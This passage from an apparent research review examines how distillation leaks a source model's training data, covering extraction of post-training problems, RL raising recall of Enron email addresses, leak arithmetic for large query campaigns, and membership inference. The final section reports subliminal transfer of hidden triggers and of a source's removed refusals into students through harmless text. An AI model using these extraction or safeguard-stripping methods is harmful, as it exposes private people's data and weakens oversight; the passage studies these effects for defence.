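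The method also worked on data from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers but does not directly teach it to write the problems. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model, reproduced some of its training problems word for word, including a polynomial division and its answer. For some problems, reinforcement learning had raised the probability of the model writing the question from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. Barbero and colleagues then extracted 57,000 problems from a similar model and used them to train a new model. Its results on four mathematics tests were comparable to those of a model trained on the original 57,000 problems.

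Barbero and colleagues conclude that distillation can amount to indirect training on the source's own data. They showed this only for open models, where the user controls the chat markers. The provider of a closed model adds the markers itself, so the method doesn't immediately work through an ordinary query interface. A distiller also supplies its own questions and normally receives only answers. If one of those questions resembles a post-training example, the answer may closely follow the expert's demonstration, but Barbero and colleagues did not measure how often that happens.

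### Reinforcement learning can bring out older text

Reinforcement learning can also make a model more likely to repeat data it memorized much earlier. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, tested this with email addresses from Enron, a US energy company whose employees' emails became public during a federal investigation.

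They chose 200 real employees, leaving out anyone whose address followed a common pattern, such as firstname.lastname, because a model could guess those. They also invented 100 people and their addresses to check for lucky guesses. Then they trained three chat models by reinforcement learning on 1,052 factual questions, such as when a little-known person's birthday is. This training data contained no email addresses.

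They asked each model for the 200 addresses before and after this training, using five wordings and ten attempts per wording. Separately, they asked each model to list any Enron addresses it knew.

| Model | Addresses recalled, before | Addresses recalled, after | Real addresses listed, before | Real addresses listed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% | 5.0% | 0 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 5.0% | 13.5% | 5 | 65 |
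| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.5% | 37.0% | 50 | 83 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 produced 74 of the 200 addresses after training, up from 31. The models never produced any of the made-up addresses, so the increase reflects real recall. DeepSeek's refusal rate stayed at 8.78%, so fewer refusals can't explain its increase either. The other two models refused somewhat less often after training, which may account for part of their gains.

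The table shows each model at the point in training where it recalled the most, so a developer who stopped training at another point might see a smaller increase. The experiment covers only one kind of personal data, from one company, and the researchers asked for the addresses directly. An ordinary query about coding or mathematics would be much less likely to produce one. Developers still have reason to test for leaks after the last round of training, because a test before reinforcement learning could miss much of what the finished model will leak.

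### Rare leaks in millions of answers

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a memorized text may appear in one answer and be absent from the next, as Lemley and Cooper explain. Suppose each query has a probability p of bringing out a particular item, such as one person's phone number. The chance that the item is missing from a single answer is 1 − p. If the queries are independent, the chance that it is missing from all N answers is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that it appears at least once is

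1 − (1 − p)^N.

The expected number of copies is p × N. The table shows this number for 16 million and 151 million queries, roughly the sizes of two of the campaigns that Anthropic has alleged. The values of p are illustrative because nobody has published one for a private item in a commercial model.

| p | Expected copies in 16 million answers | Chance of at least one | Expected copies in 151 million answers | Chance of at least one |
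|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 16 | almost 100% | 151 | almost 100% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 | 80% | 15.1 | almost 100% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.16 | 15% | 1.51 | 78% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.016 | 1.6% | 0.151 | 14% |

If one response in a million contained the phone number, a person could use the model for a lifetime without seeing it, but a large distillation campaign would almost certainly collect it. If one in 100 million did, the smaller campaign would probably miss it.

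A source may also have memorized many private items. If it holds 100,000 of them, each with a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of appearing in any one answer, a given item has only a 0.16% chance of appearing in 16 million answers, but the expected total across all items is 160 copies. A developer who checks a few sensitive records and finds them safe could therefore still be leaking others.

The value of p depends heavily on what the builder asks about. Suppose the source model repeats a confidential case report on a rare disease in one of every 100,000 answers about that disease, and never in other answers. If one prompt in a thousand concerns the disease, p averages 10⁻⁸, and 16 million queries have a 15% chance of producing the report at least once. A builder making a medical model might devote one prompt in ten to the disease, which would raise p to 10⁻⁶ and the expected number of copies to 16. A builder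 who asked only about coding would never receive the report, however many queries they sent.

Some prompts bring out memorized text again and again while others never do, so real queries are not fully independent. Barmina and colleagues found that when the input was the opening of a training document, 9.0–13.6% of outputs contained a long match. If every output had the same independent chance, ten tries would have produced at least one match for 61–77% of these prompts, but they did so for only 21.1–35.9%. For everyday sentences, the predicted 4–9% was much closer to the observed 3.3–7.2%. A builder who sends many different prompts is therefore more likely to receive a given item at least once than one who repeats a few. The second builder will usually miss it, but may collect hundreds of copies if one of the prompts brings it out.

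The same arithmetic limits what a developer can conclude from a test that finds no leaks. If an average of three in every 700,000 queries cause a leak, a test of 700,000 queries still has a 5% chance of finding none. Google's test of Gemini 2.5 was about that size and found no personal information in memorized text. Even if its scanner caught everything and ordinary queries leaked at the same rate as the test prompts, that result would be compatible with as many as 69 leaks in 16 million answers.

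## How much repeated text the student retains

When a source model writes out a memorized passage, the passage becomes one of many training examples, and the student may not learn it. In the most detailed experiment so far, a text-distilled student reproduced about 22% of the memorized passages in its training set. It reproduced under 3% of those that another model of the same size had failed to learn from the original documents. Other experiments found quite different rates, mostly because they used different tasks and tests.

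### One million web passages

Borkar and colleagues worked mainly with Pythia, a family of open models. They fine-tuned the source and a smaller baseline on the same million passages from FineWeb, a public collection of web text. They then distilled the source into two students the size of the baseline, training one to match the source's probabilities on these passages and the other on text the source generated from the passages' openings. They ran the exact-match test on all four models, using 50-token openings and continuations.

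| Model | Parameters | Passages memorized |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 12 billion | 0.33% |
| Baseline, trained on the passages directly | 1.4 billion | 0.17% |
| Student, probability distillation | 1.4 billion | 0.07% |
| Student, text-only distillation | 1.4 billion | 0.07% |

The baseline still reproduced more text than the probability-distilled student when the researchers changed the test. When they counted near-copies instead of exact ones, they found 1,104 for the baseline and 502 for the student. With openings and continuations of 100 tokens, the counts were 630 and 316. In an early trial that imitated a model's initial training, with a baseline and student of 2.8 billion parameters, the rates were 1.57% for the source, 0.27% for the baseline and 0.06% for the student.

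These totals include text that any model of this size learns easily. The overlaps between the models are more informative:

| Who else memorized the passage | Passages | Retained with probability distillation | Retained with text-only distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and baseline | 1,372 | 676 (49%) | 673 (49%) |
| Source only | 1,955 | 18 (0.9%) | 50 (2.6%) |

The passages in the top row tend to be repetitive text that a file-compression program can shrink a lot. Those in the bottom row are harder, and only these count as inherited when the student reproduces them. Text-only distillation passed on about 2.7 times as many of them as probability distillation, though both numbers are small.

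The paper also summarizes the inheritance under probability distillation as 2%, which doesn't match 18 out of 1,955. That ratio is 0.9%, the chance that the student inherits a hard passage. The 2% figure is closer to the share of the student's memorized passages that came only from the source, which is 18 out of 706, or 2.5%.

Borkar and colleagues ran four experiments, and the main one showed the least inheritance by the second ratio. In the other three, inherited passages made up 9% of what a Pythia student memorized from Wikipedia text, 13% for a student from the OLMo 2 family and 27% for one from the Qwen3 family. The main experiment's lower figure may not apply to other models.

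### Why the students memorize less

Borkar and colleagues examined 696 passages that the source and the baseline had memorized but the probability-distilled student had not. For each passage, they compared the probability a model gave the original words with the entropy of its predictions, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. The source and the baseline both gave the original words a high probability, but the source had low entropy and the baseline had much higher entropy. The researchers call the baseline's behavior forced memorization. The baseline was too small to predict the text from its context, but training with the cross-entropy loss kept raising the probability of the exact words until the baseline could reproduce them.

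Training a student to match the source's probabilities can reduce the pressure to memorize. Suppose a passage says that a meeting is in room 412, and nothing before the number helps to predict it. Training on the original text penalizes a model until it gives "412" a probability of 1. At a probability of 0.4, the loss is still −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. But if the source gives "412" a probability of 0.4, a student trained to match the source has zero loss at 0.4, so training doesn't push the probability higher.

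This can't be the whole explanation, because the relaxation nearly disappears on text that the source has memorized. Suppose the source gives "412" a probability of 0.99 and one other number the remaining 0.01. A student that splits its probability evenly between the two has a KL loss of 0.64 and a cross-entropy loss of 0.69, so the two objectives penalize it almost equally. The explanation also fits poorly with the text-distilled student, which trained with cross-entropy and still memorized only 0.07% of the passages.

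In text-only distillation, how much the student memorizes depends largely on the text it is trained on. The source generated its answers under the same conditions as the memorization test, so they contained the original continuation for the 0.33% of passages it had memorized and its own wording for nearly all the rest. The text-distilled student therefore had about 3,300 original passages to memorize, compared with a million for the baseline.

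Both models had trained on the original words of these passages, but the student reproduced only 723 (22%), about half as many as the baseline's 1,372 (41%). The experiment doesn't establish why. One possibility is that text made of a model's most likely tokens is more regular than human writing, so a student can fit most of it without storing particular passages.

### Limits of the comparison

The prompts were the openings of the source's own training passages, so practically every memorized passage reached the text-distilled student. Far fewer would reach it through ordinary queries. The 22% and 2.6% figures measure only the last stage, after a passage is already in the student's training set.

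Even that stage could work differently with ordinary queries. The researchers tested the student with the same openings that appeared in its training data. In a commercial campaign, a memorized paragraph might appear in the middle of an answer about tax software, and the student would learn to associate it with that question. A tester who supplied the opening of the original document might then get nothing, while a user who asked about tax software might get the paragraph. The probability-distilled student is even less like one an outsider could train, since it was trained on the original passages during distillation.

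In *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) avoided reusing the source's training prompts for distillation. They split a set of instructions and responses in two, trained the source on one half and distilled it using the other. The students still reproduced 11.35% of the examples that the source had memorized. But extraction worked better on classification and on questions about a supplied text than on creative writing. In the first two tasks, the prompt often determines the answer, so the students may have derived many of these responses from the prompts.

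The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of prompts. Borkar and colleagues compared distillation with training directly on the data and found that distillation led to less memorization. That is the right comparison for a company deciding how to make a small model from its own records, but an outsider distilling someone else's model never had those records to train on. For the people in the records, the relevant comparison is with a student that had no exposure to the records at all, and distillation can only add to the text that such a student has memorized.

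The baseline also narrows the count of inherited passages. The 1,955 passages in the bottom row are those that the baseline, a model of 1.4 billion parameters, failed to memorize even after training on the originals. The student also reproduced 673 passages that the baseline did memorize, and it may have learned many of those from the source's answers too. A comparison with a model that had never seen the million passages would have shown how many. Without that comparison, the text-distilled student could have inherited anywhere from about 50 to 723 passages from its source.

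### Text a model can complete without having seen it

A student can reproduce a passage exactly even if the passage wasn't in the source's outputs or any other training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues demonstrated this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) by training language models from scratch. They found 50-token sequences that a model could complete from the first 25 tokens, deleted every exact copy from the training data, and trained a new model on the rest. The new model still completed about 40% of the sequences.

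Most of these sequences were still in the data as near-duplicates or as shorter fragments that the model could piece together. Others followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model can continue without having memorized the text. When Liu and colleagues also deleted partial matches, the model could still reproduce only about 1% of the sequences. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the experiment with an OLMo 2 model and finds that the memorized sequences include many software licenses and other boilerplate.

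Borkar and colleagues' data contain a small example of the same effect. The text-distilled student reproduced eight passages that the baseline had memorized but the source had not. The source's answers to the openings of those passages didn't contain the original continuations, so the student must have learned them from other answers or in earlier training, or predicted them.

The cleanest way to measure inheritance is to train two sources that differ only in whether they saw a certain set of records, then distill a student from each with identical prompts. Suppose the student of the source that saw the records reproduces 6% of them, and the other student reproduces 4%. The source's memorization then accounts for two percentage points, and the other four come from public copies, predictable wording or the prompts. If the records are canaries, made-up records that exist nowhere else, the second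 student's rate should be close to zero, so even a low rate in the first student is meaningful. Training a large source twice is expensive, and none of the distillation experiments described here did it.

### More memorization in translation

Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, found that students memorized more than a baseline trained on the original data. They trained translation models in five language directions on 12 to 48 million sentence pairs. The source translated every input sentence in its own training set. The student trained on those translations, while a baseline of the same size trained on the original ones.

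The student reproduced 3.4% more of the original translations than the baseline did. For English to German, the rates were 12.75% for the source, 11.12% for the student and 10.65% for the baseline. An exact match is weak evidence of memorization, since a short sentence may have only one obvious translation. Dankers and Raunak therefore also counted extractive memorization, in which a model writes the full stored translation after reading at most 75% of the input. One model received a Polish phrase about the national team of Trinidad and Tobago with the words for football cut off and still wrote "Trinidad and Tobago national football team".

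| English to German | Source | Student | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training translations reproduced exactly | 12.75% | 11.12% | 10.65% |
| Share of those that are extractively memorized | 0.875% | 0.627% | 0.356% |

Across the five directions, the extractive rate was 57% higher in students than in baselines, even though the students had seen less than a fifth of the text that the baselines had, because the source's translations matched the originals for only 18.4% of the sentence pairs.

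Several differences between the experiments could account for the opposite results. A translation model has the input sentence as a strong cue and usually needs to store only a short output, whereas Borkar and colleagues' test requires 50 exact tokens of open-ended web text. The extractive measure also captures a tendency to answer before the input is complete. A student may acquire this tendency more readily from a source's translations because they vary less than human ones. Earlier translation research cited by Dankers and Raunak attributes the success of distillation to this reduced variety. In the web experiment, the baseline used its capacity to force a fit to unpredictable text, which raised the memorization figure against which the students were compared.

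The two papers mostly agree on unusual examples. Dankers and Raunak estimated how much the source's ability to produce each translation depended on having trained on that exact pair. The source copied more when this dependence was high, but the students did not. Students also copied very little of the text in which the source had low confidence. Producing an unlisted phone number depends entirely on the source having trained on it, so such a number is more like these examples than like the name of a football team.

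The translation students also memorized text that was not in the original data. They reproduced 35.3% of the source's own translations exactly, and 59% of the extractively memorized examples were in the source's wording, not the original's. In one case, the source had included a website name, AmarillasLatinas.net, in a translation because the input contained it. The student later added the name even when the input did not contain it, which the source did not do. A test that compares a student only with the original documents misses such cases. It would also miss a real person's address if the source had put it into a new sentence and the student learned that sentence. Barbero and colleagues found a similar problem when they searched for training examples by matching characters.

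### Much higher rates on a small dataset

Singh (2025), in *From Teacher to Student*, found memorization rates about 200 times those in the web experiment. Singh fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model, on 10,000 instructions with written responses, distilled it into three smaller versions, and counted how often each model reproduced a stored response exactly. The source did so for 65.4% of the examples tested.

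| Student's parameters | Direct fine-tuning | Probability distillation | Text-only distillation | Reverse KL distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 760 million | 52.3% | 47.2% | 31.5% | 9.0% |
| 340 million | 43.3% | 14.0% | 13.4% | 7.5% |
| 120 million | 33.0% | 10.0% | 12.9% | 6.0% |

The rates are probably so high because the dataset was tiny and the test was easy to pass. Each prompt contained the complete instruction and any accompanying reference text, and a correct response may be short or copied from that text. But private fine-tuning datasets are often small too. A hospital might fine-tune a model on 10,000 case notes, and a student of that model could retain far more of them than the web experiment suggests.

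All nine distilled students memorized less than directly fine-tuned models of the same size, which is consistent with Borkar and colleagues' findings. The ranking of the methods is less clear, because the text-distilled student memorized much less than the probability-distilled one at 760 million parameters but slightly more at 120 million. Singh's version of probability distillation partly trained the students on the original responses, which may explain why the largest probability-distilled student came so close to direct fine-tuning.

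Reverse KL distillation had the lowest memorization rate at every size. It swaps the roles of source and student in the KL formula, which penalizes the student heavily for giving probability to words that are unlikely under the source, but only lightly for leaving out some that are likely. For the largest student, the rate was less than a fifth of that under ordinary probability distillation, which is evidence that the builder's choice of method matters. But reverse KL needs the source's probabilities for the student's own text, so a builder with a text-only interface can't use it.

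### Whose memory generated text brings back

A student already trained on the same private data as its source can leak that data after distillation for a different reason. Training on the source's answers may bring back what the student learned earlier. *Generated Data with Fake Privacy* (Akkus, Aghdam and colleagues, 2024; USENIX Security 2025) reports results for which this explanation is a serious possibility.

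The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model was given the openings of 2,220 emails from the Enron collection and wrote the rest. Three smaller Pythia models were then fine-tuned on the resulting emails. The leak test gave each model five pairs of names and email addresses, followed by a sixth name, and checked whether it produced that person's address. The test covered 1,000 rows of the Enron data.

| Tuned model | Addresses produced before | Addresses produced after | Relative increase |
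|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 36 | 52 | 44% |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 41 | 53 | 29% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 48 | 58 | 21% |

The table shows the worst case for each model, which is the highest count across a range of training settings and four test layouts.

The most obvious explanation is that the 12-billion-parameter model leaked addresses into the emails and the smaller models learned them, but the addresses could also have come from two other sources. All the Pythia models had trained on a large public collection that includes the Enron emails, so the tuned models could have recovered the addresses from their own earlier training. The addresses could also have come from the prompts. The 1,000 test rows are among the 2,220 rows whose openings the researchers used as prompts, and the fine-tuning text included those openings, so an address in an opening could reach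 the tuned model without either model having memorized it.

Some of the increase may not be memory. The researchers accepted an answer if it was at least 80% similar to the true address. Their example of the improvement is a tuned model that answers jdoe@wellenergy.com when the true address is jdoe13@wellenergy.com. Training on thousands of company emails makes a model better at predicting how a company forms its addresses. The generated data provided many examples to learn from, with over 60,000 pairs of names and addresses in about 2,000 emails, or roughly 30 pairs per email.

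Akkus and colleagues ran two further tests that help separate these routes. In the first, they replaced the names and addresses in the Enron emails with made-up ones and repeated the experiment with the 1.4-billion-parameter model. In the second, they tuned OPT, a model from Meta that had not been trained on the Enron emails. In both tests, success rates stayed the same or rose for most layouts, with increases of about 40% for some. Neither Pythia model could have memorized the made-up addresses beforehand, so any gain in the first test must have come from the prompts or from better guessing. In the second test, OPT had no memorized Enron emails to recover, but the generator's memorization could still have contributed to the gains.

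The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning on model-generated emails can make personal data easier to extract, but not that the tuned models got this data from the generator's memory. Easier extraction matters to a builder whatever the cause.

Later work gives better evidence that the details a model recalls can come from its own earlier training. *The Janus Interface* (2023) had already raised the possibility that fine-tuning a model on some personal details could make it recall others it had learned earlier. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) first trained models on Enron names and addresses, then on unrelated text until the models recalled fewer of them. They then fine-tuned the models on name-and-address pairs the models had generated themselves, instead of real ones. Recall rose by 6 to 21 percentage points across six models. It still rose substantially when the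 generated pairs included none of the people in the test or their addresses.

They also ran the control that Akkus and colleagues' experiment lacks. They applied the same fine-tuning changes to two matched models, only one of which had seen the test addresses. Recall rose from 42% to 63% in that model and didn't rise in the other. If better guessing had caused the increase, both models should have improved. The effect was much weaker when names were randomly paired with private details, so it may depend partly on regularities in how companies assign addresses.

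Anyone who finds a private detail in a student should therefore run the same test on the student as it was before distillation, and on a copy tuned with similar text from a source that never saw the detail. The copy is needed because fine-tuning can revive a memory that may not show up in the original model. Even when the fine-tuning data is protected, the origin of a leak can be unclear. *When Privacy Guarantees Meet Pre-Trained LLMs*, a conference talk, describes synthetic financial data that showed apparent privacy leaks despite a differential privacy guarantee with ε below ten, and raises the question of whether they came from the fine-tuning data or from the base model's unknown training history.

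### How repeated copies raise retention

A student is much more likely to retain text that appears many times in its training set. Each time a passage comes up, training raises the probability that the student will produce its exact words. Training on other text then partly undoes the change. If the passage appears only once among millions of answers, little of the increase may remain by the end, but the increases from many copies add up.

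A simple calculation shows how sharp the effect can be. Suppose a phone number takes eight tokens, and the student initially gives each correct token a probability of 5%. Suppose also that each copy raises the log-odds of every correct token, ln(q/(1 − q)) for a probability q, by 0.5 after subtracting what the student forgets between copies. These values are invented, and real training gives smaller increases as the probability approaches 1.

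| Copies seen | Probability of each correct token | Chance of writing the whole number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | about 2 in a billion |
| 4 | 28% | about 4 in 100,000 |
| 8 | 74% | 9% |
| 12 | 95% | 69% |
| 16 | 99% | 95% |

Going from one copy of the number to four makes almost no practical difference, but going from eight to twelve turns an occasional leak into a likely one. This is because the student must get all eight tokens right, so its chance of writing the whole number is the single-token probability raised to the eighth power. If the source outputs the number once in a million answers, a campaign of 16 million answers would be expected to collect 16 copies. A campaign of one million would probably collect too few to matter.

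Training on the data several times has a similar effect to adding copies. Akkus and colleagues trained for four passes, so a student trained that way would process an address 16 times if the data contained four copies of it. A larger student may also learn more from each copy. In experiments by Singh and by Dankers and Raunak, memorization fell when they made the student smaller.

Retention depends on how often a text appears in the source's answers, which can differ greatly from how often it appears in the source's training data. A support engineer's private phone number might appear in only one training document but in the source's answer whenever someone asks about a certain product. The builder's filter for duplicate answers would not catch this repetition, because the phone number would appear in 16 otherwise different answers.

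## Traces of training data that cannot be read in the answers

A student can reveal that its source trained on a record even if no answer quotes any part of it. Training on a record changes the source's parameters, which slightly changes its answers to other questions. Suppose a source that trained on one patient's file gives a rare diagnosis a probability of 3% in a similar case, and would have given it 2% without the file (both figures are invented). A student that learns to match the source ends up near 3%. Nobody could recognize the patient from that number, but a tester who knows how students answer when their source has or hasn't trained on the file can make an informed guess about whether this student's source did. A count of word-for-word copies, like the one by Borkar and colleagues, would not detect this.

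In most experiments on these traces, the tester learns only whether the source trained on a record. A few students, all trained on the source's probabilities, also picked up information that no answer stated.

### How a photograph of a parrot changed other predictions

Jagielski and colleagues made the first systematic study of this effect, using small models trained on images, shopping records, hospital records and Wikipedia text. In one example, they tested whether the source had trained on a photograph of a red parrot labeled "bird". They could tell with 73% accuracy from predictions on ten other images, compared with 50% for guessing. Only two of the ten images showed birds. The rest had similar red colors, and training on the parrot had made the source slightly more likely to label them as birds.

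To tell from a student whether its source was trained on a particular record, the researchers ran the whole distillation process about 100 times, including that record in the source's training data in half of the runs. They then checked which half the student under test resembled more. On average, distillation made records harder to detect, but for 5% of the images, the test's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points between source and student. The records that were easiest to detect in the source also tended to be the easiest to detect in the student.

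The researchers also tested the source's answers directly. For each record, they kept only the ten answers that shifted most when the source had trained on it, and looked at the probability of the record's label in each. Without these two choices, the test did no better than chance, and even with them it did worse than the test on the student.

This doesn't violate the information bound, because the direct test was weaker than the best possible one. It used only ten answers and treated them as independent evidence, while training a student combines all the answers.

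These students received the source's probability for every possible label, which is far more than a chat interface returns.

### Membership signals in plain text

Text alone can also carry a trace. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on film reviews or news articles in which they had planted canaries, each repeated 12 times. The model then wrote a synthetic dataset of the same size from prompts that specified only a review's sentiment or an article's category. The tester saw only this synthetic text.

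The most successful test used pairs of adjacent words. The researchers built a word-pair model, in effect a very simple student, by measuring how often each word followed another in the synthetic text. They used it to compute a probability for the whole canary and compared the result with the same calculation on text from reference models.

| Canaries | AUC when testing the model | AUC when testing only its text |
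|---|---|---|
| Ordinary film reviews | 0.911 | 0.741 |
| Unusual text among film reviews | 0.999 | 0.620 |
| Ordinary news articles | 0.993 | 0.676 |
| Unusual text among news articles | 0.996 | 0.654 |

A person reading the synthetic text would not have noticed any trace of the training data. In one version of the experiment, each model wrote about 685,000 words. When a model had trained on a 50-word canary, an average of 29.6 of the canary's word pairs appeared somewhere in its text, compared with 28.0 when it had not. For runs of four words, the averages were 4.9 and 4.1. Runs of eight words almost never appeared in either case.

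Differences this small can compound because the test multiplies them. A 50-word canary has 49 pairs of adjacent words. If training on the canary made each pair 2% more probable (an invented figure), the whole canary would become about 2.6 times as probable (1.02⁴⁹).

The text still revealed much less than the model did. A canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data for the test on the text to work as well as the test on the model.

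As the researchers made canaries less predictable, the model memorized them better and the test on the model improved, but the test on the model's text eventually got worse. For random strings of tokens, the test on the text was close to guessing, because a random string has almost no influence on how a model writes film reviews. By the same reasoning, an isolated password in a source's training data would leave little trace in answers about other subjects.

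The most exposed canaries among the film reviews, with an AUC of 0.76, began like an ordinary review and ended in unusual text. Many private records have this form. A support email, for example, may open with a common complaint and end with a customer's name and account number. A builder whose prompts concern similar complaints is more likely to collect traces of that email.

### Six distillation methods compared

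Zhang and colleagues tested students directly, using source models from the GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 families. They split an instruction dataset into two halves of 5,500 examples each. They drew the members and non-members for the test at random from this same dataset, so the test should give an AUC of about 0.5 for a student with no connection to the source.

On students from six distillation methods, the best of seven membership tests had an AUC between 0.64 and 0.83, depending on the method. On the sources, the best test scored between 0.93 and 0.98. The highest figure for a student came from ImitKD, a method in which the student writes text and learns to match the source's probabilities for it.

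The builder's choice of method therefore considerably affected how much the student leaked. In a separate comparison, training with reverse KL gave lower AUCs than ordinary KL. Using more student-written text raised the AUC, in one case from 0.69 to 0.76. Smaller students leaked slightly less, with average AUCs of 0.61, 0.59 and 0.58 for three sizes of GPT-2, from largest to smallest.

The ranking changes when the tester can tolerate only a few false alarms, with students that trained on the source's text leaking the most. The tests found 67% more members in these students than in students trained by the other methods for OPT models at a 1% false positive rate, and 58% more for Llama models at a 5% rate. But the absolute numbers were low. Averaged over tests and methods, a tester who wrongly flagged 1% of non-members would have found about 1.6% of members in the GPT-2 students and 1.8% in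 the OPT students.

Zhang and colleagues say leakage from text was higher because the sources copied sentences from their training data into their answers. They infer this from how strongly the sources had memorized that data, not from searching the answers. If they are right, part of the result comes from copying that a person could have found by reading the answers.

The sources were also unusually easy to test, because each had been fine-tuned on only a few thousand examples. One web page among the billions of documents in a commercial model's initial training data would probably leave a much weaker trace. The results apply better to a model that a hospital or law firm fine-tuned on its own files.

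The paper describes its 11.35% memorization figure in two ways. In the introduction, it is the share of the source's memorized examples that the students also memorized. In the results section, it is the share of examples for which the student reproduced the same number of tokens as the source. Under the second definition, an example counts if the source and the student each reproduce three tokens of it, but not if the source reproduces 32 and the student 31. This definition is more specific, and under it the figure does not measure how often a memorized example passes to the student.

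### What probabilities add

Probabilities can carry the content of a record as well as evidence that the source trained on it. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, trained sources on random facts, none of which can be inferred from the others. They then trained students on each source's probabilities for some of the facts and tested the students on the rest.

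A simple model shows how this can work. Suppose the source multiplies each of 1,000 input numbers by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is positive. Such a model can memorize random yes-or-no labels for nearly 2,000 inputs. Say it has memorized 1,500, and a builder obtains its probabilities for 1,000 of them. Here, each probability reveals the exact total, which gives one equation in the 1,000 unknown weights. Solving the equations recovers all the weights, and with them the labels of the 500 inputs that the builder never queried. Because the labels were random, yes-or-no answers for the same 1,000 inputs would have revealed nothing about the other 500.

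In a test on a model with 1,600 weights, students recovered at least 99% of the held-out labels once they had slightly more than 1,600 totals. Larger networks have no such simple solution, but their students can still recover held-out labels. Behrens and Zdeborová fine-tuned GPT-2 on 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each with one of 1,000 labels chosen at random. Students started from the same pretrained model and learned from the source's probabilities for some of the sequences.

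| Share of sequences the student trained on | Held-out labels the student got right |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 80% | 65.2% |
| Guessing | 0.1% |

Another experiment separates memory from general skill. A small source model memorized 3,830 sums in modular arithmetic, which works like a clock with 113 hours, without learning the rule for adding. Students trained on enough of these sums perfectly answered the memorized ones held out from their training. But they did no better than the source on sums outside its training data, so they had learned its memorized answers rather than the rule.

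Small probabilities contributed to the effect. Students recovered fewer held-out labels when the smallest probabilities were set to zero, and Behrens and Zdeborová suggest that a student trained on only the top few might not recover those labels. Raising the temperature, which flattens the probabilities, strengthened the effect over much of the range. Jagielski and colleagues found a similar but mild trend for membership. When they lowered the temperature from 4 to 0.1, the share of members they could detect at a 0.1% false positive rate fell to about a quarter.

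This is the clearest demonstration that a student can recover a fact that appeared in none of the source's answers, but the conditions were very favorable. The researchers knew the source's training inputs and used them as prompts. The student usually had the same architecture as the source, and each missing fact was a single label from a fixed list. A home address has many more possible values than such a label, and an outsider building a student doesn't know which prompts the source was trained on.

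### Traits and skills that pass through unrelated text

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from source to student through text unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues first showed it in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A developer gives the source a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats, and collects its answers to unrelated queries. The answers may be only lists of numbers. When the developer then fine-tunes a student on them and asks it about animals, the student often shows a preference for cats too.

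The signal seems to be concentrated in a few places in the text. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites Schrodi and colleagues' finding that the transfer of traits depends on rare positions where source models with different traits would predict different tokens. Masking those positions mostly stops the transfer. Readers cannot identify them from the text, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes the patterns as invisible to human inspection.

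*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a student could acquire something that existed only in the source's training data, which is closer to a private record than a liking for cats is. The researchers created a small neural network with random parameters that turned four whole numbers into four others, and trained a source on 50,000 examples of its inputs and outputs. The source then wrote 250,000 lists of words and answered 10,000 unrelated instructions, and the researchers removed anything that contained digits or words used in the task.

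A student trained on the source's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens learned part of the function. Its predictions explained 38% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92% for the source. A linear formula fitted to the original examples explained 27%, so the student had learned more than the general trend. A student trained on the text alone explained none of the variation. It learned only the format of the private training examples, replying with four numbers every time, compared with 0.1% of the time before training.

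Text was enough to strengthen a skill that the student already had. Dubiński and colleagues trained a source to count letters in phrases and had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. A student trained on those answers went from 27.3% to 59.8% correct, while the source scored 95.2%. In a weaker version of the experiment, they trained a control student on answers from the original model, and it did not improve. One possible reason the two tasks had different results is that bringing out an existing ability takes less information than conveying a new function. This would fit the earlier finding by Li, Chen and colleagues that fine-tuning can revive a model's memory of email addresses.

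A student can also inherit conditional behavior. The researchers trained a source to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then had it write sequences of numbers. The student, which again received probabilities, answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names.

A student can also lose safeguards this way. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) suppressed a source's tendency to refuse harmful requests by altering its internal activity, then trained students on its text answers to harmless prompts. For Qwen2.5, the strongest alteration raised the source's rate of harmful answers from 4% to 92%. The student's rate was 60%, compared with 6% for a student of the unaltered source, so the student inherited (60 − 6)/(92 − 4), or 61%, of the change. For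 Llama 2 the figure was 32%, and weak alterations had almost no effect on the student. Refusals help stop a model from giving out a person's address, and a builder who checks only the content of the source's answers could miss their loss.

Private records may not leak in the same way. These students learned a disposition or a skill that shaped many of the source's answers, whereas a phone number may come from a single document and affect almost none. Each student also started from the same model as its source. Dubiński and colleagues note that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* cites recent work in which traits passed between different models when the queries covered a broad range of subjects. Commercial distillers usually work across model families, but they send broad queries.

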